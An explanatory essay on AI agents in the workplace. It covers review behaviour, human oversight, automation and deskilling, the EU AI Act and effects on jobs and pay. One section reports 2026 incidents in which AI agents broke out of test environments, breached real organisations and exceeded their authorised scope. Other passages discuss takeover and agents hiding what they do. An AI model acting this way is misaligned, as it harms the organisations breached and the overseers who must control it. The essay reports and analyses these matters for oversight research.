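- ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to the manager, had drafted them.
- Alex, a human employee who reported to the manager, had drafted them.

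The researchers left out 44 people who failed an attention check, so the final sample was 813. Only 713 of these submitted reviews that could be scored.

Across the whole sample, calling the author an AI employee instead of a tool made no significant difference to any main outcome. The effects appeared only among managers whose organisations already had AI agents on a chart:

| Outcome | AI on the chart: average for "AI tool" | AI on the chart: change for "AI employee" | No AI on the chart: change for "AI employee" |
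|---|---|---|---|
| Review score (F1, from 0 to 1) | 0.44 | −0.069 | +0.015 |
| Planted errors caught | 37% | −7.1 points | +1.5 points |
| Asked for further review | 50% | +22.1 points | −3.1 points |
| Responsibility managers took themselves | 51% | −9.3 points | +0.5 points |
| Responsibility they gave the AI system | 19% | +8.4 points | +1.7 points |

The draft's headline figure, a 16 per cent fall in error catching, is the fall in the review score. This score combines recall, the share of errors caught, with precision, the share of flagged passages that really were errors:

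F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The share of errors caught fell from 37 to about 30 per cent, a relative drop of roughly 19 per cent. Before the experiment, 66 per cent of managers with AI on the chart said they reviewed AI-generated content thoroughly, compared with 59 per cent of the others.

Requests for review rose by 44 per cent, from 50 to 72 in every 100 managers, when managers who asked gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half the errors and lost three if they had caught more. The researchers had planned these stakes because they expected most managers to ask for another reviewer if they had nothing to lose, and nearly all of them did when there were no stakes. The extra requests from managers with AI on the chart were sensible in one respect, because they matched the managers' poor results more closely.

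A rough calculation suggests that the company might not miss more errors overall with the employee label than with the tool label. Suppose each requested reviewer finds 37 per cent of the errors that the first manager missed. The two stages would then catch about 49 per cent of errors with either label, because the employee label would lead the first manager to catch fewer errors but more managers to request a second reviewer. With the employee label, the company would pay for 44 per cent more second reviews. If those reviewers also assumed that checking was someone else's job, more errors would get through.

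The managers didn't seem to trust ALEX-3 more than the tool, as they were no more confident in signing off the documents. "It's not that they necessarily think it's so good," Wiles said in HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*. She thought they had decided that the work was no longer their job. Krass said in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* that one manager told the researchers about an office with an agent named Kevin, where people ask why Kevin made a mistake when something goes wrong. That leaves open which person is responsible, and business leaders in a Wharton survey, reported in Entrepreneur's *Who’s at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?*, were split between the agent's user, the user's manager and the risk team.

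### How far to believe the result

Many accounts of the experiment left out the most important condition. BCG, the consultancy where most of Wiles's co-authors work, reported in *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* that managers found 18 per cent fewer errors when the author was an AI employee, without mentioning a subgroup. Rogelberg (2026) also presented the effect as general in her Fortune article, *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*. She added that participants given an AI employee worried more about losing their jobs and had less trust in how AI would be used. In the March draft, those links come from the survey, where leaders' language was correlated with managers' worries. The experiment found no effect on job worries.

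The published figure also varies between versions. HeadTopics' Japanese report *「AI社員」が作った資料、人の書類よりチェックが甘くなる？* describes a version with the same 813 people, no significant average effect and a 17 per cent fall in the subgroup. HRD describes a July version with a 16 per cent fall, again only for organisations with AI on the chart. Whether the figure is 16, 17 or 18 per cent matters much less than whether it applies to all managers or to about a quarter of them.

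Researchers who compare enough subgroups will eventually find an effect by chance, so it matters whether this team planned the comparison by organisation chart in advance. The public registration (Bedard, 2026, *AI Framing and Review Behavior*) dates from three days before the managers started reviewing. It lists the three labels and the main outcomes but not that comparison. The full analysis plan is not public, and in the March draft, the team states only that it registered the outcomes. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the team planned the comparison.

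The subgroup was also small. If 23 per cent of the 813 had AI on the chart, the subgroup was about 190 people, or roughly 60 for each label. The difference between managers with and without AI on the chart was clear for requests for review and weaker for errors. For responsibility, it was significant only at the 10 per cent level, which is looser than the usual 5. Wiles and colleagues did check whether heavy use of AI, company size or working in the technology industry could explain the pattern, and none of them reproduced it.

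The descriptions differed in length of service as well as job title. Managers read that they had "recently started using" the AI tool, but that ALEX-3 had been on their team for six months. People might reasonably check a colleague of six months less than new software. The result justifies repeating the experiment with equal lengths of service and a published plan that names the subgroup.

In the meantime, Wiles and colleagues recommend that companies give every agent a human owner and set minimum standards for review. Both steps take little effort and would be sensible even if the effect turned out to be due to chance.

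### When checking hardly ever pays

People may also stop checking a machine's work because it rarely fails, regardless of job titles. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that companies will find it harder and more expensive to motivate people to oversee AI as it becomes more reliable.

Suppose a clerk values the effort of checking an invoice at $1, always spots an error if she checks, and is rewarded only for the errors she catches. A reward of $10 per error makes checking worthwhile if one invoice in ten is wrong, but she needs $1,000 per error if only one in 1,000 is wrong. The company could lower the reward she needs by planting errors. With one planted in every 50 invoices, about $50 would be enough, and the company would also learn how many of the planted errors she misses.

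*Delegation and Verification under AI* reaches a related conclusion by modelling rational workers with no bias towards machines. Small differences in how well they can verify AI output lead to sharply different behaviour. Workers who check well become more valuable with AI, while others delegate too much and check too little, so their work can get worse for the employer even though AI raises their basic chance of success. Training people to check invoices might therefore do more good than warning them not to trust the agent.

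### What each arrangement asks of trust

| Arrangement | What people have to trust | What would show that the trust is well placed |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | This output, on this kind of task | On cases with known answers, users accept right outputs and reject wrong ones |
| Colleague | Also that it will warn the others when it can't do its part | It reports most planted problems and raises few false alarms |
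| Supervised worker | Work that nobody opens, and its respect for limits on what it may do | Random samples of unopened work, and logs of what it tried to do |
| Manager | Its orders and scores, and the chance of getting a wrong one corrected | Independent people score the same work similarly, and justified appeals succeed |
| Merger | That a suggestion reflects what the person wants | The person still rejects false suggestions, and can disconnect and judge the results |
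| Takeover | That machines will treat people well when nobody can stop them | No test could establish this in advance |

Trusting a machine manager is different from trusting an invoice agent, because the workers who have to trust the manager didn't choose it. The workers Lee interviewed for *From Tool to Agent* said that they complied with an AI manager by default and were worse off if they didn't. They said they had been able to question human managers, learn from them and negotiate exceptions. A courier who obeys the app because refusing costs her money is relying on it, but her obedience isn't evidence that she trusts it or that it deserves trust.

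Superficial details can also change how people judge a machine manager. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) cites an experiment in which people rated identical AI managers differently depending on whether they were presented as male or female. Staff surveys are therefore weak evidence that a machine manager is fair. A company would learn more by having people score the same work without seeing the machine's scores, then comparing the two sets.

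A clerk who supervises agents and reviews only the cases they flag learns almost nothing about the mistakes they don't notice. She also needs to review a random sample that includes unflagged cases, and to draw a new sample whenever the company changes the model.

In the other arrangements, people can start with little trust in a machine, trust it more as its record grows, and withdraw that trust after a failure. After a takeover, they can no longer withdraw it. As Bostrom argued, a machine with a perfect record under supervision might have behaved well because people could still switch it off.

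## Can people keep control of work that machines do?

Withdrawing trust from a machine does little good unless somebody can also step in. Suppose the invoice agent is about to send $9,000 to a fraudster's account at two in the morning. A clerk can prevent the loss only if she has five things: information, such as an alert that the account is new; time to look before the money leaves; the competence to recognise that the supplier's letter is forged; the authority to hold a payment without first asking the finance director; and a working means to stop the transfer.

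Even all five may not be enough. According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), a person who oversees a machine also needs self-control and intentions that fit the role. A clerk who is half asleep, or afraid of annoying the director, may let the payment through.

| Arrangement | Information | Time | Competence | Authority | Means to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | The user sees each result | The tool waits for her | She still practises the job | Hers | She stops using it |
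| Colleague | Good on her own part; the agent has to tell her about the rest | Enough, if the agent can hold work | She keeps it for her own part | Shared with the director | Either can hold a payment |
| Supervised worker | Reports and samples | Scarce | Fades without practice | Hers, at least formally | Works only before the money leaves |
| Manager | Directors see totals, workers see their own orders | Little for workers | Workers keep their trade but stop planning | The directors' | The directors' |
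| Merger | She may not know which judgments are hers | Almost none, if the machine acts on predicted wishes | Hard to test apart from the machine's | Hers or her employer's | Disconnecting |
| Takeover | Whatever the machines provide | No use without authority | Likely to fade | None | None |

A company can cheaply give workers authority over a machine by writing it into their job descriptions, and can cheaply add a stop button to a menu. Making sure workers have the time and competence to use them costs money every week, so a company that wants to look in control without paying much will tend to neglect time and competence.

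### Ironies of automation

Fitts and his colleagues had warned that people who only monitor a machine grow inattentive and may lose the skill they need in an emergency. They get less practice the better the machine works. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) worked out what this means for operators in factories and power plants who watch an automatic system and take over when it fails.

An experienced operator brings a process to a new target level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overcorrects and makes the output swing above and below it. Bainbridge argued that an expert who has spent years only watching a machine run the process may be a beginner again. The expert also has to take over when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.

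The operator will also know too little about what is happening. Operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone just called in by an alarm has no such preparation and must either act on very little information or spend time catching up.

Bainbridge cited studies in which even highly motivated people couldn't keep their attention on an uneventful display for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators write down the readings doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

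Her most serious point is that if a computer makes decisions faster than a person and weighs more factors, nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. That judgment is a poor test if the company bought the computer because human judgment wasn't good enough for the job.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the most spending on training. She also suspected that the first generation of automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand. An automated invoice department could have the same problem. Its first supervisors would be former clerks who had seen hundreds of disputes, but their replacements might never have settled one.

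Bainbridge suggested that operators run the process by hand for a short part of each shift, or practise on a simulator, though a simulator can't reproduce unforeseen faults. Likewise, the clerk could process 20 invoices a week without the agent, which at 5 minutes each would take about 4 per cent of a 40-hour week. For failures too fast for any person to handle, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the plant.

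### Do doctors lose their skill?

Researchers can use colonoscopy to test whether skills fade when people work with AI. A doctor moves a camera through the bowel, looking for growths called adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Hospitals can compare what doctors find without the software before and after they have grown used to it.

A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four centres in Poland introduced it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the results, which were the only direct evidence of skill loss that its search found. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of the 648 they did without AI.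 The 6-point drop means that roughly one patient in 17 may have gone home with a growth that the same doctors would previously have found.

But nobody randomly assigned the doctors to use AI, so the patients may have differed between the two periods, or detection may have been falling for another reason. The link remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors, but they could adjust only for those they had measured. The margin of error also ran from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so the true fall might be small.

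A newer trial in Norway found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the share in which a doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
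|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found growths more often while they had the AI. They seemed to keep some of that gain afterwards, but the remaining gain disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues accounted for which doctor did each colonoscopy. The three doctors who had found growths least often at the start did fewer than 30 colonoscopies each in the last phase, which raised the group's average. Experienced doctors' detection rates hardly changed.

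The Polish and Norwegian results could both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unassisted work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear some time after doctors stop using AI. Even a temporary loss would be a problem if a hospital's system crashed, because its doctors would have to work unassisted before they had time to recover.

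The Norwegian trial was also too small to settle the question. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall of about 5 points, nearly as large as the Polish one. These doctors found no more growths with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

Learning with AI may even help beginners. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who had trained with AI later did better on their own than doctors who had trained without it. The comparison included only six doctors, so a couple of talented trainees could have produced the difference.

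None of these studies tested Bainbridge's main worry, because the doctors still held the camera and searched every bowel themselves. A clerk whose agents process all the invoices gets much less practice than those doctors. If skill does fade with disuse, she probably stands to lose more of it than they do.

### Tracking and tracing

Bainbridge asked whether a person can take over from a machine. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) asked when a machine's actions count as being under human control even though nobody takes over. Diplomats and campaigners had demanded "meaningful human control" of autonomous weapons without agreeing on what it meant. A person who presses a button whenever a light comes on is part of the system but hardly controls it. The two philosophers proposed two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

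The first is tracking, which means that the system has to respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation and to the facts those reasons depend on, so that its behaviour would change if either did. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It was accurate only because most of the wolves stood in snow, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. An invoice agent could fail in the same way if it had learned to recognise genuine invoices by a supplier's usual layout. It would pay the right bills until a fraudster copied the layout.

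The second condition is tracing. At least one person who designs or uses the system must understand both what it can do and that others may hold her responsible for its effects. Suppose programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that only the army is responsible for its use, while commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Neither group meets the condition, so even if everyone means well, the weapon is outside meaningful human control.

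On this account, a person doesn't have to approve every action to keep control, so companies could still control agents that work too fast for anyone to approve everything they do. Engineers can also improve control by changing the surroundings, for example by giving self-driving cars separate lanes so that they never meet a cyclist.

The account leaves open whose reasons the system should track. Delivery software may track the company's reasons perfectly but not the courier's. The account's conditions help to establish whether anyone is in control, but a courier would also want to know who is. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still serve bad ends.

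### One wrongful arrest

When a machine causes harm, people may find nobody to blame or may blame the wrong person. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". Their makers can't predict what they will do, so blaming the makers seems unfair, and blaming the machine would be pointless. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, worried that the blame would fall on the nearest human, even one with little control over what happened. She called this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. By taking the blame, the person protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

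Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) discusses a case from Detroit. In January 2020 police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches after face-recognition software wrongly matched a shop's security footage to his driving-licence photograph. The police were supposed to treat the match as a lead to investigate, and they still had to decide whether to arrest him.

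The arrangement failed at tracking. The software compared faces, so it would have produced the same match even if Williams had been in another country on the day of the theft. Only the officers could have taken his whereabouts into account, and they didn't investigate enough to find out that he was innocent.

Tracing is harder to judge from outside. The specialists who supplied the match knew that such matches were often wrong, but they didn't make the arrest. The arresting officers may have thought the software was more reliable than it was. If so, as with the programmers and commanders, no one both understood the tool and expected to answer for it.

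Matthias's responsibility gap looks narrower in this case than his argument suggests. No engineer could have predicted that the software would pick out Williams, but anyone who knew its error rate could have predicted that it would sometimes pick out an innocent person. It is therefore fair to hold whoever decided how the police should use the software responsible for such errors.

The city's police chief blamed poor investigative work more than the software. He had a point, because the officers could have checked the match and didn't. They were less helpless than the people Elish had in mind. But the officials who bought the software and decided how much checking a match required share the blame.

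A person who oversees a machine may not feel responsible for it. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which people oversaw a drone that crashed. Those who had no meaningful choice felt that they knew less and had contributed less to the crash than those who had one. This reaction seems fair, and it suggests that companies can't make people responsible just by adding an approval button.

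### Article 14

European law tries to secure human oversight through the design of machines as well as the duties of people. Under *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, companies must design high-risk AI systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. High-risk systems include many that affect people's jobs, credit or treatment by the police. Software that assigns work to couriers based on their behaviour would normally count, but an agent that only pays invoices probably wouldn't.

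The people who oversee such a system must be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and watch for anomalies
- stay aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

The words "safe state" matter because stopping can do harm. If the clerk halts the agent halfway through a batch and nobody knows which bills it has paid, the company may pay some of them twice.

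Article 14 covers in some detail the information overseers need and their means of stopping the system. Another part of the Act requires companies that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. But Article 14 sets no minimum time for each case, so a bank could give a trained employee every power it lists and still assign them 400 loan decisions to review in one morning.

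For systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can exempt the police and border authorities if they consider this rule disproportionate. Someone in Europe whom the police misidentify, as happened to Robert Williams in Detroit, might therefore not get the second check.

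In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier examine the duty to make people aware of over-reliance and find that the Act divides responsibility for the problem unevenly between companies that make AI systems and those that use them. This matters because the maker can print a warning, but the employer decides how many cases each person has to review, and someone who knows she tends to trust the machine too much still can't check 400 cases properly.

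These duties were due to apply from August 2026. Amendments that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026).

### Oversight on paper

Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms in government, and he thinks such rules can do harm. He argues that research gives little reason to think people can do the oversight these policies require. He also argues that promising human oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty or controversial algorithm, because the agency can tell critics that a person will catch its mistakes. If that person can't, the rule has shielded the algorithm from criticism and let the agency blame the overseer for the mistakes.

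Before an agency used an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

The best reply is that much of Green's evidence concerns one person judging one output at a time, and oversight can involve much more. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes three layers of oversight. A radiologist might correct an AI system's report on one patient. A developer might follow the system's results over thousands of patients and retrain it when they get worse. A compliance officer might use patients' complaints to force the hospital to act. Similarly, if an agent were holding back small suppliers' bills twice as often as large suppliers', an analyst could see the pattern in a month's records, while a clerk checking a single invoice could not.

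Supporters of the European rule can add that Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so a maker may not sell a high-risk system for a use in which nobody can oversee it effectively. On this reading, the article gives regulators a reason to reject the systems that Green worries about.

That is a good answer to Green's second objection if regulators test whether overseers can do the job. Article 14 doesn't itself require a test of whether real overseers can catch planted errors under their usual workload. Without one, a maker could point to a stop button and a training course and call the system controllable. The slower layers also come too late for the first people a system harms. A monthly analysis might have revealed a pattern of false matches in Detroit, but it wouldn't have kept Williams from being jailed.

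Green's view is closer to that of Gaube and colleagues than it first appears. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces harm, and they warn that bad designs create an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. Green goes further by requiring evidence that oversight works before anyone uses the system, which is safer when mistakes can put people in jail.

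### When agents exceeded their authority

In 2026, even the companies that build the most capable agents had trouble supervising them. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test that was supposed to be isolated. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

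OpenAI had the authority to stop its agents throughout the Hugging Face attack, but it didn't know in time that it needed to. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face made it public on the 16th. OpenAI didn't find out until the 20th that its own agents had probably been responsible, even though few organisations know more about AI agents.

METR, which investigated the incident, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. At 10 seconds each, one person would need nearly 200 hours, or about five working weeks, to look through them, so more diligent reading wouldn't have been enough. Supervisors of agents this fast need limits that take effect before anyone looks, and automatic alarms for attempts to cross those limits. Bainbridge made similar recommendations for failures too quick for an operator, and advised against building a system if its failures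 would be unacceptable and nothing could reliably stop them.

The incidents are much weaker evidence about takeover, because people could still reverse the situation. OpenAI contained its agents, later paused some of its training, and held back GPT-6.1 Astra before the public could use it. METR thought the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test's scoring worked, which is very different from trying to take control of people. Still, stopping these agents doesn't prove that people could stop more capable ones, especially any that had learned to hide what they were doing. The incidents also have little bearing on gradual disempowerment, which could happen even if every agent stayed within its authority.

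## What happens to jobs and pay

Companies will use agents wherever doing so saves enough money, even if they never learn to supervise them perfectly. How many clerks then keep their jobs depends partly on which tasks the agents take over and partly on how much more customers buy when prices fall.

### A job as a bundle of tasks

Most economists who study automation use some version of a model that Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo explained in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019). In the model, a job is a bundle of tasks. Automation displaces workers from some of them. It also makes the product cheaper, so customers may buy more of it, which raises demand for workers in the remaining tasks. New tasks also appear that people do better than machines, such as programming after the invention of the computer.

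Imagine a bookkeeping firm that pays invoices for other companies. Each client's monthly batch takes ten one-hour tasks, and a clerk costs $20 an hour, so a batch costs $200. The firm has 100 clerks who each work 160 hours a month, enough for 1,600 batches. Then a machine takes over six of the ten tasks for $20 a batch. The clerks' remaining four hours cost $80, so a batch now costs $100, and competition forces the firm to halve its price.

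clerks needed = batches × human hours per batch ÷ 160

| | Demand grows strongly | Demand hardly grows |
|---|---|---|
| Batches a month | 4,800 | 1,920 |
| Clerks needed | 120 | 48 |
| Clerks needed if clients also pay for a new one-hour task | 150 | 60 |

The same machine can add 20 jobs or eliminate 52. Without new tasks, the firm would have to sell two and a half times as many batches to keep all 100 clerks. That seems unlikely for invoices, because cheaper processing doesn't increase the number of bills a company receives. Most of the growth would have to come from companies that used to do the work themselves.

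A mediocre machine can be worse for workers than an excellent one. If the machine cost $110 a batch instead of $20, the firm would still buy it, because it replaces $120 of labour, but the price would fall only to $190. Even in the market with strong demand, sales would rise by only about 8 per cent if customers were as sensitive to price as before, and the firm would need just 43 clerks. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such inventions "so-so" technologies.

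The example covers only one firm. Clients who save $100 on bookkeeping will spend it on something else, and that spending employs other people, though not necessarily the 52 clerks.

How the firm uses the machine also matters. In the table below, checking time for supervised agents is 27 per cent of working time, the ratio from OpenAI's GDPval test.

| Arrangement | Who does what | Human hours per batch | Growth in sales needed to keep every clerk |
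|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Clerks do all ten tasks, six of them in half the time | 7 | 1.4 times |
| Colleague | The agent does six tasks; clerks do four and spend an hour coordinating | 5 | 2 times |
| Supervised worker | Agents do all ten tasks and clerks check them | 2.7 | 3.7 times |

The tool looks safest for jobs, but it cuts the price least and so attracts the fewest new customers. If the market didn't grow, 30 of the 100 clerks would lose their jobs even with the tool.

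### The youngest workers

If AI is already taking over routine tasks, beginners should be affected early, because they do many of those tasks. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) looked for this effect in records from the payroll company ADP. They followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at a fixed set of US firms from January 2021 to June 2026, and sorted occupations into fifths by how much of their work a language model could affect.

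They found no sign of mass job losses. Between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and June 2026, employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Workers aged 22 to 25 were the exception. Their employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three:

0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81

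Young workers' employment in exposed jobs was 19 per cent below where it would have been if it had kept pace. The gap was 15 per cent a year earlier. Older workers showed no comparable gap, and average base pay followed much the same trend in exposed jobs as in others.

Two details fit the task model well. The declines came mostly from firms hiring fewer young people, not dismissing more, and they were largest in occupations where people mainly used Claude to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks.

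When the economists allowed for how many workers in each occupation had degrees, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrank from 18 points to 9, which also makes it harder to blame AI. Something else, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, could have hurt educated young workers. Or AI could be good at what universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect.

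The gap is also much smaller in a national survey, the American Community Survey. From 2022 to 2024 it was about 2 points, which could have been due to chance, compared with 13 in the ADP sample. The two sources nearly agree on professional, information and financial services, so the result is more credible for office work than for the whole economy.

A fixed set of firms might also miss jobs created elsewhere. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) argues that job losses from automation show up before job creation, and separates employment at existing businesses from that at new ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues got similar results when they let firms enter and leave the sample, but ADP's clients are mostly larger firms. They write in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) that they can't yet say definitively whether AI is causing the changes.

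### The case for blaming remote work

The jobs that AI can affect are largely the jobs that people can do from home. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.77 between occupations' exposure to AI and their suitability for remote work, where 1 would mean the two rankings were identical. Software developers and management consultants are near the top of both rankings, and electricians and janitors are near the bottom.

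Remote work could hurt beginners even without AI. Managers find it harder to supervise people they don't see, and beginners learn less from colleagues who work elsewhere. Lambert and Schindler cite research in which engineers who sat near their co-workers received 18.3 per cent more feedback.

One study covered 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. Taken separately, AI exposure and remote work each predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the share of new hires who were junior, when the researchers compared occupations two standard deviations apart. When they analysed both together, the remote-work effect remained, but the AI effect shrank sharply and often could not be distinguished from zero.

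The timing also supports them. In *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the Harvard economist David Deming notes that the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT. A study by Joshua Mask, described by Temple University (2026), found lower earnings among new workers in occupations suited to remote work, but no consistent harm in occupations exposed to AI.

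Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to repeat Lambert and Schindler's calculation with payroll data, and AI exposure still predicted a decline. They suspect the results differ because Lambert and Schindler used online career profiles and job advertisements instead. The studies also defined "junior" differently, with Brynjolfsson's group using age and Lambert and Schindler using the position and the worker's history.

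Statistics may not be able to separate the effects of remote work and AI completely, because one may have led to the other. A firm that reorganised its junior work so that people could do it at home, from written instructions and shared files, also made that work easier to hand to an AI system. A statistical analysis would then attribute some job losses to remote work even though AI was the final cause. Lambert and Schindler don't rule out large effects from AI. Their evidence stops in 2025 and concerns the balance between junior and senior hiring, so it doesn't cover the effects of a technology that reduces both.

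### Graduates in the summer of 2026

By the summer of 2026, AI was much more common at work, so any effect on new graduates should have been easier to see. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used the government's monthly household survey to examine unemployment from June to August among people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education. It compared the rate with earlier summers because graduates' unemployment is nearly 2 percentage points higher in summer than in the rest of the year.

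Unemployment among recent graduates didn't spike, nor did it rise significantly compared with unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. Fairlie and Wu still found no significant increase when they included graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking, which added nearly 2 percentage points to the rate. According to TechRadar's *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect*, the summer averages since 2022 had ranged from 6.3 to 7.8 per cent.

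This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in 2026, but weaker evidence against a gradual decline. The comparison years begin in 2022, so the baseline would already include part of any problem that had built up since then. A graduate who wanted to be an analyst but now serves coffee also doesn't count as unemployed. In the ADP data, she would appear as a loss in an exposed occupation and a gain in a less exposed one. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in that data fell by only about 2 per cent, so the two results can both be right.

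KERA News' *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026) gives a June unemployment rate of 5.7 per cent for recent graduates aged 22 to 27, compared with 4.1 per cent for all workers. But EPI's *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment had also risen among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI.

### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they use AI. Employ America reports that only 3.7 per cent did in September 2023, and argues that graduates' prospects had started to worsen years earlier. Figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok reported in August 2026 show the share rising from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. The Bureau changed its question in November 2025, as *AI and the Two Margins of Work* notes, so the rise from 3.7 to 22 per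 cent partly reflects the new wording.

The early figure is low, so AI probably didn't cause much of the fall in junior hiring in 2022 and 2023, unless firms hired fewer juniors because they expected AI to do the work soon. The recent figure shows that more firms use AI, but it doesn't measure how much they use it or whether anybody lost a job.

An experiment can get closer to the cause, though this one measured only what managers said they would do. In *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany (2026) asked managers at 1,435 German firms to imagine a lasting need for more staff. Half read that the extra work was standardised, and the others read that it required judgment, knowledge of the context and independent problem-solving. Managers who read about the complex work were 0.54 points less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI instead of hiring a beginner. Managers therefore seem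 to consider the work juniors do, not just how junior they are.

The managers also expected AI to reduce their hiring over the next two years, with larger cuts for beginners than for experienced workers. Rost and Stephany had predicted that firms would instead increase their hiring of experienced workers to check AI's output.

### Which tasks workers would give up

Companies usually decide which tasks to automate, but workers have their own preferences. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations on 844 computer tasks from their own jobs. For 46.1 per cent of the tasks, workers on average leaned towards automation, even after being prompted to think about job security and enjoyment. Their most common reason was to free up time for more valuable work.

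In 45.2 per cent of occupations, workers most often chose equal partnership (H3) on the five-step Human Agency Scale, and workers generally preferred more human involvement. Shao and colleagues expected this preference to cause friction as agents improved. One weakness is that the question asked how much collaboration a task would need, so the answers mix what people want with what they think AI can do.

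To compare these wishes with what was possible, 52 AI experts judged what agents could do at the time. That produced four groups:

| | Experts thought agents could do it | Experts thought agents couldn't yet |
|---|---|---|
| **Workers wanted it automated** | "Green light" | Research opportunity |
| **Workers didn't** | "Red light" | Low priority |

The researchers also matched companies backed by Y Combinator, an investor in start-ups, with the tasks their products handled. About 41 per cent of these matches were in the bottom row, so investors were putting a lot of money into automating work that people would rather keep.

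The experts gave their opinions in the first half of 2025 and agreed only moderately with one another. Agents have improved so much since then that many tasks have probably moved from the right-hand column to the left. The workers' answers may stay valid for longer, but they concern single tasks. A clerk could be happy to give up six dull tasks out of ten, but her employer might then need only half as many clerks.

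### What people who direct agents earn

Nobody has good figures on the pay of people who supervise agents. ADP's records use a 2010 list of occupations, which has no category for this work.

In theory, pay could rise or fall. David Autor and Neil Thompson, whose work Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite, argue that it depends on which tasks the machine takes. Suppose a firm calls its clerks "agent bosses". If the agent enters the data and the clerks settle disputes, the firm may need fewer clerks but pay them more, because fewer people can do the remaining work. If the agent settles the disputes and the clerks only click "approve", almost anyone could replace them, and their pay will tend to fall.

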